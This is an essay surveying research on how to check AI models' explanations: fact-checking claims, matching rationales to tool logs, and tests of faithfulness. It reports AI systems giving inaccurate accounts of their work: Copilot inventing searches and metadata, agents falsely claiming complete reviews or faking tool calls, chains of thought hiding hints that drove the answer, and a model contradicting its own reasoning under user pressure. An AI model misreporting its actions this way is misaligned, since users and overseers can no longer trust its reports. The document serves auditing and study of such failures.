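A claim is false if a record contradicts it. It is unsupported if the source the model cited, or the records the checker has consulted so far, do not back it up. It is uncheckable if no record the checker can access could show whether it is true. The checker's log counts both unsupported and uncheckable claims as undetermined, but an unsupported claim is worth another search.

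Oomen and colleagues give the example of a claim that SriLankan Airlines flies only Airbus aircraft, apart from a discontinued air-taxi service. The source text confirmed that the air-taxi service had ended but did not describe the rest of the fleet. Their system marked the claim Not Supported, which was correct for that source but does not establish whether the airline flew only Airbuses.

A single percentage hides these differences. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, labels claims as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, but its precision score is the share that are supported. A report with seven supported claims and three contradicted ones would get the same score as a report with seven supported and three unverifiable, though someone deciding whether to act on a report would want to know whether the unsupported claims were contradicted or unverifiable.

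The difference may matter less for ranking models. Rahman and colleagues normally left unverifiable steps out of their scores. When they tried other rules, such as counting these steps as unsupported, the ranking barely changed.

### A patient's chart and a red light

The six types also fit rationales about other subjects, although the records used to check them differ. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes Cedar, a system that predicts outcomes for young people with diabetes and cites values from their medical records. Cedar cited 70,246 values across about 6,500 patients, and all but 4 matched the chart. Cedar audits its own work, so an ordinary chatbot might not do as well.

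These matches confirm observation claims, because the chart is part of Cedar's input. A claim about what a patient's blood sugar actually was on a given day is an event claim. If a laboratory had mixed up two samples, Cedar could quote the chart accurately and still be wrong about the patient.

A correct quotation may also fail to support the statement it accompanies. *CliniCARE-Bench* requires cited evidence to come from the right patient and visit and to fit the timing of the claim. A real test result from an earlier hospital stay would not show that a patient is ill now.

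Some evidence for Cedar's inference claims comes from two pediatric endocrinologists, who read only its cited evidence and reasoning and reached the same prediction in about nine of ten cases. This suggests that Cedar's reasons support its predictions, although reading an argument for a prediction may also have influenced them. Neither result shows whether the cited values caused Cedar's prediction.

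A driving system might explain, "The light ahead is red, so I am braking." A reviewer can check the camera image to see whether the light looks red, the traffic signal's log to see whether it was red at that moment, and the car's data to confirm that it braked. Whether the red light is a reason to brake depends on traffic law and on whether the light applies to the car's lane. If the light were a red left-turn arrow and the car were in a through lane, the car would not need to brake for it.

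It is harder to check whether the red light caused the braking, because a stopped lorry in front would also make the car brake. There is reason to doubt such explanations. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested two driving models by inserting rationales that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. As long as the models had camera images or data on their own recent motion, they planned nearly the same path whichever rationale they were given.

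The written rationale therefore had little or no effect on how these models drove. The light itself could still affect their driving through the camera image. Separating the two effects requires changing the image, and *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) does this by removing the object that the model's reasoning cites.

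### How much AI developers' own material can be checked

Cedar's designers built it to cite evidence, but much of what AI companies publish about their own models is harder to check. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) tested whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers, using only the information released with each claim. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the evaluation conditions.

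The 21% measures how often AI developers write claims about their models' performance, safety and reliability in a form that outsiders can verify. These claims are company statements, not rationales that models wrote, so the figure doesn't estimate how much of a rationale an auditor could check. The sample was also small, and Chaudhury presents it as a proof of concept. Still, clearer wording and a fuller description of the test would remove two of the three main obstacles without giving anyone new access.

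*From Claims to Compliance*, a larger audit by Mahule, used a looser standard and also found wide gaps in support. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (short documents describing a model) and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

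## Checking what the model says it did

The invented rationale about the Slovenian road includes the sentence "I ran a reverse image search and found no earlier copy." This claims that a search ran and that it returned no match. Most physically checkable claims are about the outside world, but these two are about how the model reached its answer, and a log of its tool calls is enough to check both.

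A false action claim shows that at least part of a model's rationale is unfaithful, which a false observation claim doesn't necessarily show. Suppose a model misreads a blurred shop sign as "Venezia" and answers Venice. Its observation claim is false, but the rationale may still be faithful, because the misreading may have produced the answer. If the model says "I ran a reverse image search" when no search ran, however, that claim can't be part of an accurate account of how it reached its answer, and an auditor doesn't need an intervention test to establish that.

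### Copilot's invented investigation

The two Valencia rationales come from the Tow Center's 2025 test of seven models: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The center gave each model ten news photographs from prominent agencies and asked whether each picture was real and who had taken it, where and when. A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

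CJR reports that only 14 of the 280 queries, or 5%, produced an answer with the correct location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, at just over a quarter. The models got the location right more often than the date, and the date more often than the photographer. Searching by description can mislead a model, because one description may fit many pictures. For example, o4-mini-high mistook a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because both pictures showed a partly collapsed ceiling.

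In its answer about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot claimed to have extracted the camera metadata and run reverse image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex. It also claimed to have used Shadow Finder, Bellingcat's tool for working out where a shadow could have fallen, and to have searched US Copyright Office records. It concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture on 23 June 2025 at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

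The metadata claim is the easiest to refute. The Tow Center had uploaded a screenshot with no such metadata, which anyone with the file could confirm without seeing Copilot's log. Proving that the searches never ran would take a log, but Copilot's answer is strong evidence that they didn't, because three working reverse image searches would probably have found a widely published news photograph.

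GPT-5 classified a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated, partly because "a thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable outlets. The answer alone doesn't show whether GPT-5 searched with the image, searched with a description of it, or didn't search at all. This matters because failing to find a picture by describing it is very weak evidence that nobody has published it.

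These models are now old. OpenAI no longer has o4-mini in production, and the Tow Center tested GPT-5 soon after its release in August 2025. Some newer tests instead measure whether chatbots can recognise AI-generated media. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) found that three leading chatbots failed to recognise videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in 78% to 95% of prompts. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported in 2026 that Grok had taken an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances for a real scene. Such errors don't show that a chatbot misreported its steps, because it can reach a wrong verdict without inventing a search. CJR couldn't say how often the models in its own test had misreported their steps, only that it had happened several times.

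### How often agents misreport their work

Better figures come from agents, models that use tools over many steps, because the software around them usually keeps a log. In an early case, in April 2025, the research group Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it claimed to have taken actions it had never taken. OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims about its actions to training in which graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

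The software that runs a model's tool calls can also be at fault. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 older models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of runs reported results from a tool when no call had been executed. This happened largely because a model could write a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the software then accepted the answer without running the call. The user still received a false account, but a developer could prevent many such errors by making the model wait for the result.

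A model's answer can sound plausible even when the model skipped a tool call. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when Gurram looked for words from a reference text in its answers, and 5.6% when he checked which tool calls had run and whether the answers matched the tools' output.

Much newer models also misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. They counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line unique to it through a tool. Even by this standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. The combined share of incomplete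 runs with these misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and complicated because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false reports, so false reports may be less common on easier work. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

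*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 agent reports from real programming sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. Users notice such errors too. *Babysitting AI Agents*, a 2026 study of failures that users described, classed 679 accounts (10.3%) as cases where an agent had misrepresented what it did.

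Wholly invented actions may be a small part of the problem. Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after users objected. Only 13 misreported whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed, while 235 overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a repository and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the changes never reached the place the user had asked for. A check that looked only for invented actions would have passed the report. (Errors that nobody noticed may break down differently.)

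### Matching a rationale to a log

An auditor needs a log that the model didn't write. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out that an agent writes its plan and its final report, while the surrounding software records the tool calls as they happen. A list of steps inside the model's answer is still part of its explanation, even if it looks like a log.

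The agent should also be unable to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Checking the files afterwards isn't a good substitute for a log, because an agent can delete or overwrite the traces. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests with a planted file that a program could load in place of the intended one. One agent reported that the planted file had never run, but an independent audit log had recorded 19 executions.

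Even a genuine log may record what the model requested instead of what the computer did. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) found that the command tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. The auditor should therefore ask for both the requested command and the executed one.

The auditor looks in the log for an entry that matches each action claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich began with a simple rule, which was to find the first entry whose target contains the name of the file or command in the claim. They reversed the rule for claims such as "I did not change the settings file," which pass if no entry touches the file. The object of the action has to match as well as its type. *CodeV* (2025) studied two models that could crop and enlarge parts of a picture. At least one crop contained the object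 in question in only 57% of cases for one model and 43% for the other, so a log entry for a crop didn't show that the model had looked in the right place.

Next, the auditor compares the result the model reported with the one the tool returned. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues ran a code checker, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." That line showed that the check had run, but the checker can print it even when it has found errors, and a later run found one. DeepEyes, a model with a crop tool, misreported results more plainly. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, gave it crops that lacked the object it was looking for, it claimed to see the object 98.8% of the time.

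If the log doesn't contain a call's result, repeating the call may recover it. Gurram replayed 10,396 calls to his simulated tools and got the recorded result every time. Web search results change from day to day, so the log has to store them.

Finally, the auditor looks for actions that the rationale omits. Some omissions are normal. Across 5,851 programming sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's final report mentioned about one action in eleven, and the proportion didn't depend on whether the session later needed human correction. The auditor is looking for the few omitted actions that would change how a reader judges the answer. An invented log for the road photograph shows the difference:

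| Logged call | What came back | In the rationale | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse image search with the photograph | Error: request timed out | "I ran a reverse image search and found no earlier copy" | The search ran, but the result is misreported |
| Text search for "white post black cap reflector" | Ten links | Not mentioned | Minor omission |
| Opened a photo-sharing page | The same photograph, captioned "Near Maribor" | Not mentioned | Serious omission, since the caption could explain the answer |

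The last row would matter most to an auditor, and checking the rationale's claims about posts, signs and rain could not have revealed it. It also contradicts the claim that there was no earlier copy.

Many users can't get a log, but they can still ask for something the action should have produced. For example, GPT-5 sometimes gave the Tow Center correct links to pages that contained the photograph. A working link is good evidence that the model found the page, although it doesn't show how.

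### A search that ran and changed nothing

In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie report an experiment in which models left a decisive hint out of their explanations. They see logged steps as a partial remedy for unfaithful reasoning. They contrast a narrated trace, in which a model describes its reasoning, with a constructive one, in which a system works through searches, tool calls and subtasks. In a constructive trace, they argue, executing the steps *is* the reasoning. The trace may contain errors and omissions, but it provides "at least a lower bound on faithfulness" because the system carried out the recorded steps.

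Suppose an agent runs one search, ignores the result and answers from memory. The log shows that the search happened, but the search had no effect on the answer. A log can therefore establish that the agent did at least the recorded work, but not that any of that work shaped the answer, so it gives no useful lower bound on faithfulness.

Agents do behave roughly this way. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) gave an agent one tool that searched and returned short snippets, and another that opened the full passages. On three sets of 1,000 questions, the agent answered 215, 261 and 617 without opening any passages. It may still have used the snippets, but you couldn't tell from the search log alone.

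*From Evidence to Action* (2026) removed a record that an agent should have had before acting. The three agents tested still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the episodes. In 65 of the 66 episodes where they acted, the log included a call to the tool that should have returned the missing record. Some of these calls may have come after the action, but they could easily have reassured a reader who saw only that the agent had called the right tool.

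Richards and colleagues could reply that even an ignored search is part of the process. In some cases, searching does affect the answer. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how far DeepEyes favoured the right answer over its strongest rival, on a scale from −1 to 1. The margin rose by an average of 0.412 after the model received the crop it had requested, and by 0.359 after it received an irrelevant crop from the same picture. Most of the gain came from making the call, whatever the crop showed. A rationale that credited the answer to a detail in the crop would usually have been wrong about the reason, even though the call was in the log.

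Richards and colleagues' argument works better when software puts a tool's output straight into the answer. If a program prints the total that a calculator returned, the logged calculation produced that total. When a model reads the output and then writes the answer, the log can still rule out some sources, because a search that never ran can't have contributed a result. A complete log therefore lists every tool result that could have affected the answer, but it doesn't show which ones did.

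Two models can produce similar logs but differ greatly in how much they rely on what the tools return. Wang and colleagues replaced every crop the models requested with a random one from the same picture. DeepEyes scored 83.3% with the real crops and 83.8% with the random ones, while Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. Part of that drop came from runs in which Mini-o3 kept requesting new crops until it reached its limit and gave no answer, but its accuracy stayed well below normal even when the researchers forced it to answer.

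## Why true claims do not make a rationale faithful

Suppose a chatbot places a photograph in Valencia and a checker tests six claims from its rationale. The number plate has a blue band, the walls have stone trim, the log shows the search that the model mentioned, and the other three claims are true as well. Many readers would now trust the whole rationale, including what it implies about how the model found the city. Their reasoning has four steps:

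1. The checked claims are true.
2. So the rationale's claims are mostly true.
3. So the rationale is reliable.
4. So it reports how the model reached its answer.

The first step depends only on careful checking. The second is reasonable if the checker didn't pick just the easy claims. The third is acceptable as long as "reliable" means that the rationale gets facts about the street and the search right. But the fourth step needs "reliable" to mean that the rationale is right about what led the model to its answer. The checker has no evidence of that, because the sample contained no influence claims and no photograph could have settled one.

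A model can describe a photograph correctly without being able to report what led it to an answer, because the two tasks require different abilities. With human witnesses, checking some claims often does help in judging the others. A witness who correctly remembers the colour of a door and the time of a train earns some trust about a conversation nobody else heard, because all three reports depend on the same attention and honesty.

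A geographer who saw only the photograph and the chatbot's answer could give many true and relevant reasons for that answer without knowing anything about the chatbot. A model that explains its answer afterward can do the same, and a more knowledgeable model has more true statements to choose from.

A correct answer doesn't show that a rationale is faithful either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured the faithfulness of chains of thought and found no consistently clear association between faithfulness and whether the answer was right.

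### Four combinations of truth and faithfulness

A rationale can be true without being faithful, and faithful without being true:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims true** | A model predicts heart disease and cites the patient's age, and a different age would have changed its prediction | A model picks a television show "because it was a big hit", but mainly picks it because it came first in the list |
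| **Claims false** | A model's reasoning states that a black cap is red, and the model answers "red" because of that statement | Copilot names a photographer on the strength of metadata that the file did not contain |

The heart-disease case follows an illustration in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), where two patients differ only in age and the model gives them different answers. The Copilot case comes from the Tow Center's test.

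The television case is also real, and comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched models' responses to real users' prompts for odd behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its chain of thought explained that the show "was a big hit". When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Fame may have played some part, but position in the list mattered more, and the chain of thought didn't mention it. A fact-checker would have confirmed that the show was a hit without discovering the effect of its position.

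The red cap example comes from *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026). They took questions about everyday photographs that a model could answer unaided, and wrote one false statement at the start of its reasoning. Across ten models, the false statement determined the answer 46.0% of the time on average, even though the photograph was still available. With a neutral sentence in the same place, 94.3% of answers were correct. So when a model answered "red", the false statement about the cap usually was the reason. A checker with the photograph would be right to fail the rationale, but wrong to call it an invented justification.

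Lyu and colleagues wrote the false statements themselves, so their figures don't measure how often models' own misreadings mislead them. They also tried a version that began "Looking at the image", which led almost every model to accept the false statement more often. That version is less faithful because the statement still drives the answer but didn't come from looking at the image.

### Explanations that leave out a hint

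Spot checks are least useful against rationales that are true but unfaithful. Researchers can produce such rationales by adding a hint to a prompt. They then find the cases where the answer changes and check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

Richards and colleagues did this with six small open-weight models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, OLMo, Mistral, Llama 3.1, and two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The 450 questions came equally from three sets, covering school science, arithmetic and yes-or-no facts. Each model wrote out its reasoning and answered, with and without an extra line that presented the correct answer as the user's guess. Adding this line raised accuracy by 2.6 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model and the question set.

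They then sampled 30 cases per model, 180 in all, in which the model was wrong without the guess and right with it. The first author read each explanation and judged whether it acknowledged the guess and, if not, whether its steps were logically valid and sufficient to reach the answer. Of the 180 explanations, 173 left the guess out (90% to 100%, depending on the model), and 87 of those 173 were logically correct (36% to 59%).

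A spot checker could redo all the arithmetic in one of those 87 explanations, find no mistake, and still not learn that the answer had been in the prompt. A careful checker might find the faults in the other 86, but finding an arithmetic error wouldn't reveal the hint either.

Richards and colleagues claim only to have shown that such explanations exist. They don't estimate how common these explanations are on ordinary questions, and they argue that no current method can. One person did all the labelling, and the sample included only cases where the answer had changed.

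The guess may also not have caused every change. They report no control in which the prompt gained a harmless sentence instead. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, notes that even adding "Please answer this question" can make a model perform worse. Without the guess, the six models scored between 10% and 44% on the yes-or-no questions, where tossing a coin would score about 50%. Some of their "wrong" answers may therefore have been unusable responses that a slightly different prompt would have fixed. In those cases, the guess that the explanation left out may not have decided the answer.

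Models trained to reason at length acknowledge hints more often. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint on 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests by Chen and colleagues had put the figure at 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. (Such rates depend partly on the judge. Young reports that three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.)

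The result also depends on which text the checker reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their answer texts. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A more mundane explanation is that answers are shorter than the reasoning and leave out much else too. Either way, a user who sees only the answer text gets a less complete account.

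Newer commercial models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. All thirty models tested in August 2026 were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it had led them to a wrong answer than when it had led them to the right one. This is a problem for spot checks because rationales for right answers are the most likely to pass. Failing to mention the hint may be less serious in those cases, because a model given the right answer can also work out a proper solution.

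More than half of the thirty models, including several recent Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, show only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, an outsider can't tell whether the original reasoning did.

### Right reasoning, wrong answer

When a user pressures a model, it can reason to the right answer and then give the wrong one. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) calls this unfaithful capitulation. The researchers asked a model a question and then challenged its answer in eight further rounds. The challenges included doubt, appeals to experts and suggested wrong answers, but no new evidence.

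Qwen3-32B was asked where tonsil tissue is commonly found and correctly chose C, between two folds at the back of the mouth. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again and concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but told the user that it was D.

On two sets of multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues looked at the first round in which Qwen3-32B's stated answer changed from right to wrong. Its reasoning still reached the right answer in about half of these cases (50.7% of 67 and 50.0% of 40). With the model's reasoning mode switched off, the shares fell to 12.8% and 14.6%. But reasoning also made the model less likely to give in to pressure. On the first set, it gave in 12.0% of the time with reasoning on and 30.1% with it off, so the mismatch was a larger share of a smaller number of failures.

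The mismatch occurred less often on arithmetic problems, in 8 of 25 cases (32%). Li and colleagues attribute this to the form of the task, in which the answer is the last line of the working.

Li and colleagues used a language model to label each chain's conclusion. They had GPT-4o check 100 of the mismatches, and it agreed on 86, reached no verdict on 13 and disagreed on one. Some of the chains were probably less settled than their labels suggest. Nearly all the strong evidence also comes from one family of models, because the other two rarely gave in.

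A checker with an anatomy textbook could confirm the facts about tonsils in that chain, but those facts would support a different answer from the one the user received. This failure is easier to catch than a hidden hint because anyone who can see the reasoning can compare its conclusion with the answer, without any outside record.

Correcting a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer is harder. Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning when they disagreed, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points on one set and 1.7 on the other. After repeated challenges, the reasoning contained both the right option and the user's wrong one, and the model often chose the wrong one when it rewrote its answer.

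Pressure from a user can also make the reasoning itself wrong. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that reason about images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's wrong belief in both its reasoning and its answer in 38.9% of cases after a single challenge, and in 51.1% under sustained pressure. Checking claims against the image is more likely to work in these cases, because the reasoning may misdescribe the image.

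### Citations that a model did not use

A citation implies that the page supports the statement and that the model relied on the page to make it. A checker can verify only the first by opening the page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the first citation correctness and the second citation faithfulness. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) A model may already have an answer and then attach a page that agrees with it, which they call post-rationalization. They found that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness.

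In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with better controls. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a question and five passages, and told it to end each sentence of its answer with one citation. They then copied four words from the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, and asked the question again.

In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still among the five passages.

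The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers. These agents did no better, so this kind of training evidently doesn't teach a model to cite what it used.

The test is weakened by the added words, which put part of the answer into the passage, so the model may actually have used the cartoon summary the second time. The test shows most clearly how easily a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage.

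Evidence from a model's internal activations supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to add a citation. For a question about the capital of Uganda, whether "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question had a large effect, but the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. They conclude that a model may decide whether to cite through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

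### Whether an omission makes a rationale unfaithful

In the hint experiments, an explanation counts as unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reject that rule. A chain of thought, like any explanation short enough to read, has to leave things out. They call this incompleteness and reserve "unfaithful" for explanations that don't match the model's reasoning.

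To support the distinction, they ran other tests on explanations that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole chain with an ellipsis and checked whether the answer changed, which would mean the chain had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one small model with one type of hint.

They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They sampled many explanations per question and kept the n samples in which the model had followed the hint. If c of these mention it, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen samples does so is

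faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When the prompt attributed the hint to a Stanford professor, one model scored close to 0.9 at k = 16, though the other small models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was incompleteness.

However, a model can score high even if its explanations seldom mention the hint. If only 13% of samples mention it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. An auditor usually has one rationale, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time.

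Zaman and Srivastava answer that more samples hardly helped the small models mention hints that were hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. If the mentions were random, they argue, more samples should have helped about equally for every type of hint. This isn't decisive, because a model that mentions a hint once in a thousand samples would also show almost no improvement.

A better argument comes from swapping chains. They took the chain that a model had written with the hint in its prompt, removed the hint, and gave the model the question and that chain. They then calculated

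p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

where x is the question without the hint, c is the chain the model wrote for it, c_h is the chain it wrote with the hint present, and p is the probability of the hinted answer. For the professor hint, the difference was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The chains didn't mention the professor, yet they carried part of the professor's influence. They were therefore more than justifications composed after the fact.

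But something can influence the answer through a chain without being mentioned in it. Suppose a caption biases a model toward Slovenia, so it lists a road's Slovenian features and omits the Austrian ones. Every listed feature may be real, and the list may help produce the answer, but the reader wouldn't learn why the list is one-sided. Such a chain would meet Barez and colleagues' causal relevance condition for faithfulness but fail their completeness condition.

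Part of the dispute is about what "faithful" means. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that an explanation's purpose and use must settle what it claims about the model, because the explanation alone does not. An auditor who wants to know whether a model located a road by its posts can ignore a faint contribution from the colour of the sky. But if a caption revealed the location, a rationale that left it out would mislead the auditor, whether one calls the rationale unfaithful or incomplete.

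Even if Zaman and Srivastava are right about the word "faithful", their evidence does not support inferring faithfulness from true claims. It comes from sampling the model again, changing its prompt, chain of thought or parameters, and decoding its internal activations, not from checking claims against the world.

### Explanations that help to predict a model

Mayne and colleagues make a more practical defence. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, and they tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The questions had two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The score is the share of the possible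 improvement that the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 79%, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained some information about how the models decided.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. It explained that the numbers were equal, which a checker would have confirmed, and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation still favored going straight.

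The same limit applies to the patient questions. The model's only information about the patient is a short profile, so any explanation that quotes the profile accurately will pass a spot check, whether it helps the predictors or misleads them. An explanation helps them by indicating which facts counted toward the answer, and comparing it with the profile doesn't test whether that indication is right.

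Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations helped nearly as much. The gap was largest for the GPT-5 family, one of five tested, where the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Much of the benefit seems to come from reasons that any competent model could give for the answer, like the geographer's. The remaining gap is some evidence that models' explanations contain a little information specific to their own decisions.

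These results may not extend to less structured tasks. Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar test on unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. The explanations of two Qwen models didn't help any of five predictors, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, because Mayne and colleagues' cases came from tables with a fixed set of features. A photograph of a road has no fixed set of features, so it is unclear which result applies better to rationales about places.

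## How much a passed or failed check tells

In the Valencia photograph, the flood water is brown and someone's shirt reads "Venice Beach", so both clues would pass any careful check. A chatbot that was told the picture showed a flood in Valencia, but never saw it, could easily guess that the water was brown but would almost never guess what the shirt said. Confirming the shirt clue is therefore much better evidence that a model saw the photograph.

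A likelihood ratio puts a number on this difference. It is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Here the hypotheses are that the model took its claims from the photograph (L, for looking) and that it made them up (M):

pass ratio = P(pass | L) / P(pass | M)

failure ratio = P(fail | L) / P(fail | M)

A ratio above 1 favours looking, a ratio below 1 favours invention, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. The checker multiplies their starting odds by the ratio, so even odds and a ratio of 4 give odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability, that the AI looked.

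Some invented figures illustrate the difference. A model that looked might get the colour of the water right 98% of the time, and a model that made it up 90% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it is almost no evidence that the model looked. A failure has a ratio of 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, which is stronger evidence that the model made the colour up. An obvious remark is therefore worth checking mainly because it might fail. For the shirt, pass rates of 90% and 0.1% would give a pass a ratio of 900.

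How well a clue identifies a place is separate from how well it shows that the model looked at the picture. The shirt was poor evidence that the street was in Venice, but excellent evidence that Grok had seen the picture. The reverse also happens. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu, world champion of GeoGuessr, a game of locating street-level images, placed a road in Galicia, in Spain. Its flat, wide signposts were good evidence for Spain, because they are common there but not in Portugal. But a model that had already guessed the road was Spanish could mention such signposts without looking for them, and it would often be right.

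### How often made-up reasons match an expert's

To calculate a ratio, a checker needs to know how often made-up claims pass. *GeoRC* offers a rough substitute because it deliberately produced made-up explanations and scored them alongside real ones.

Three expert GeoGuessr players wrote the benchmark's 800 chains of reasoning for 500 scenes from the game. One was Casapu, and the other two rank in the game's top 0.01%. All three covered a shared set of 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves. They were instructed to describe an object's visible features, which a non-expert could look for in the image, instead of using a label such as "an Austria bollard".

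A small language model, Qwen3-4B, compared each statement in a model's chain with the whole expert chain for that scene and gave it up to 100 points for how closely the evidence matched. The average is the chain's precision. Qwen3-4B then scored each expert statement against the model's chain, and that average is the recall. A chain with a few well-chosen clues has high precision and low recall. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

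To test the judge, the experts graded 225 chains by hand. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.69 and differed by about 12 points on average. A judge that could also see the photograph did worse, with a correlation of 0.50. Seeing the photograph may still be useful for checking claims, because the experts were grading how well two chains agreed, and a judge that marked down false statements could differ from them for good reasons.

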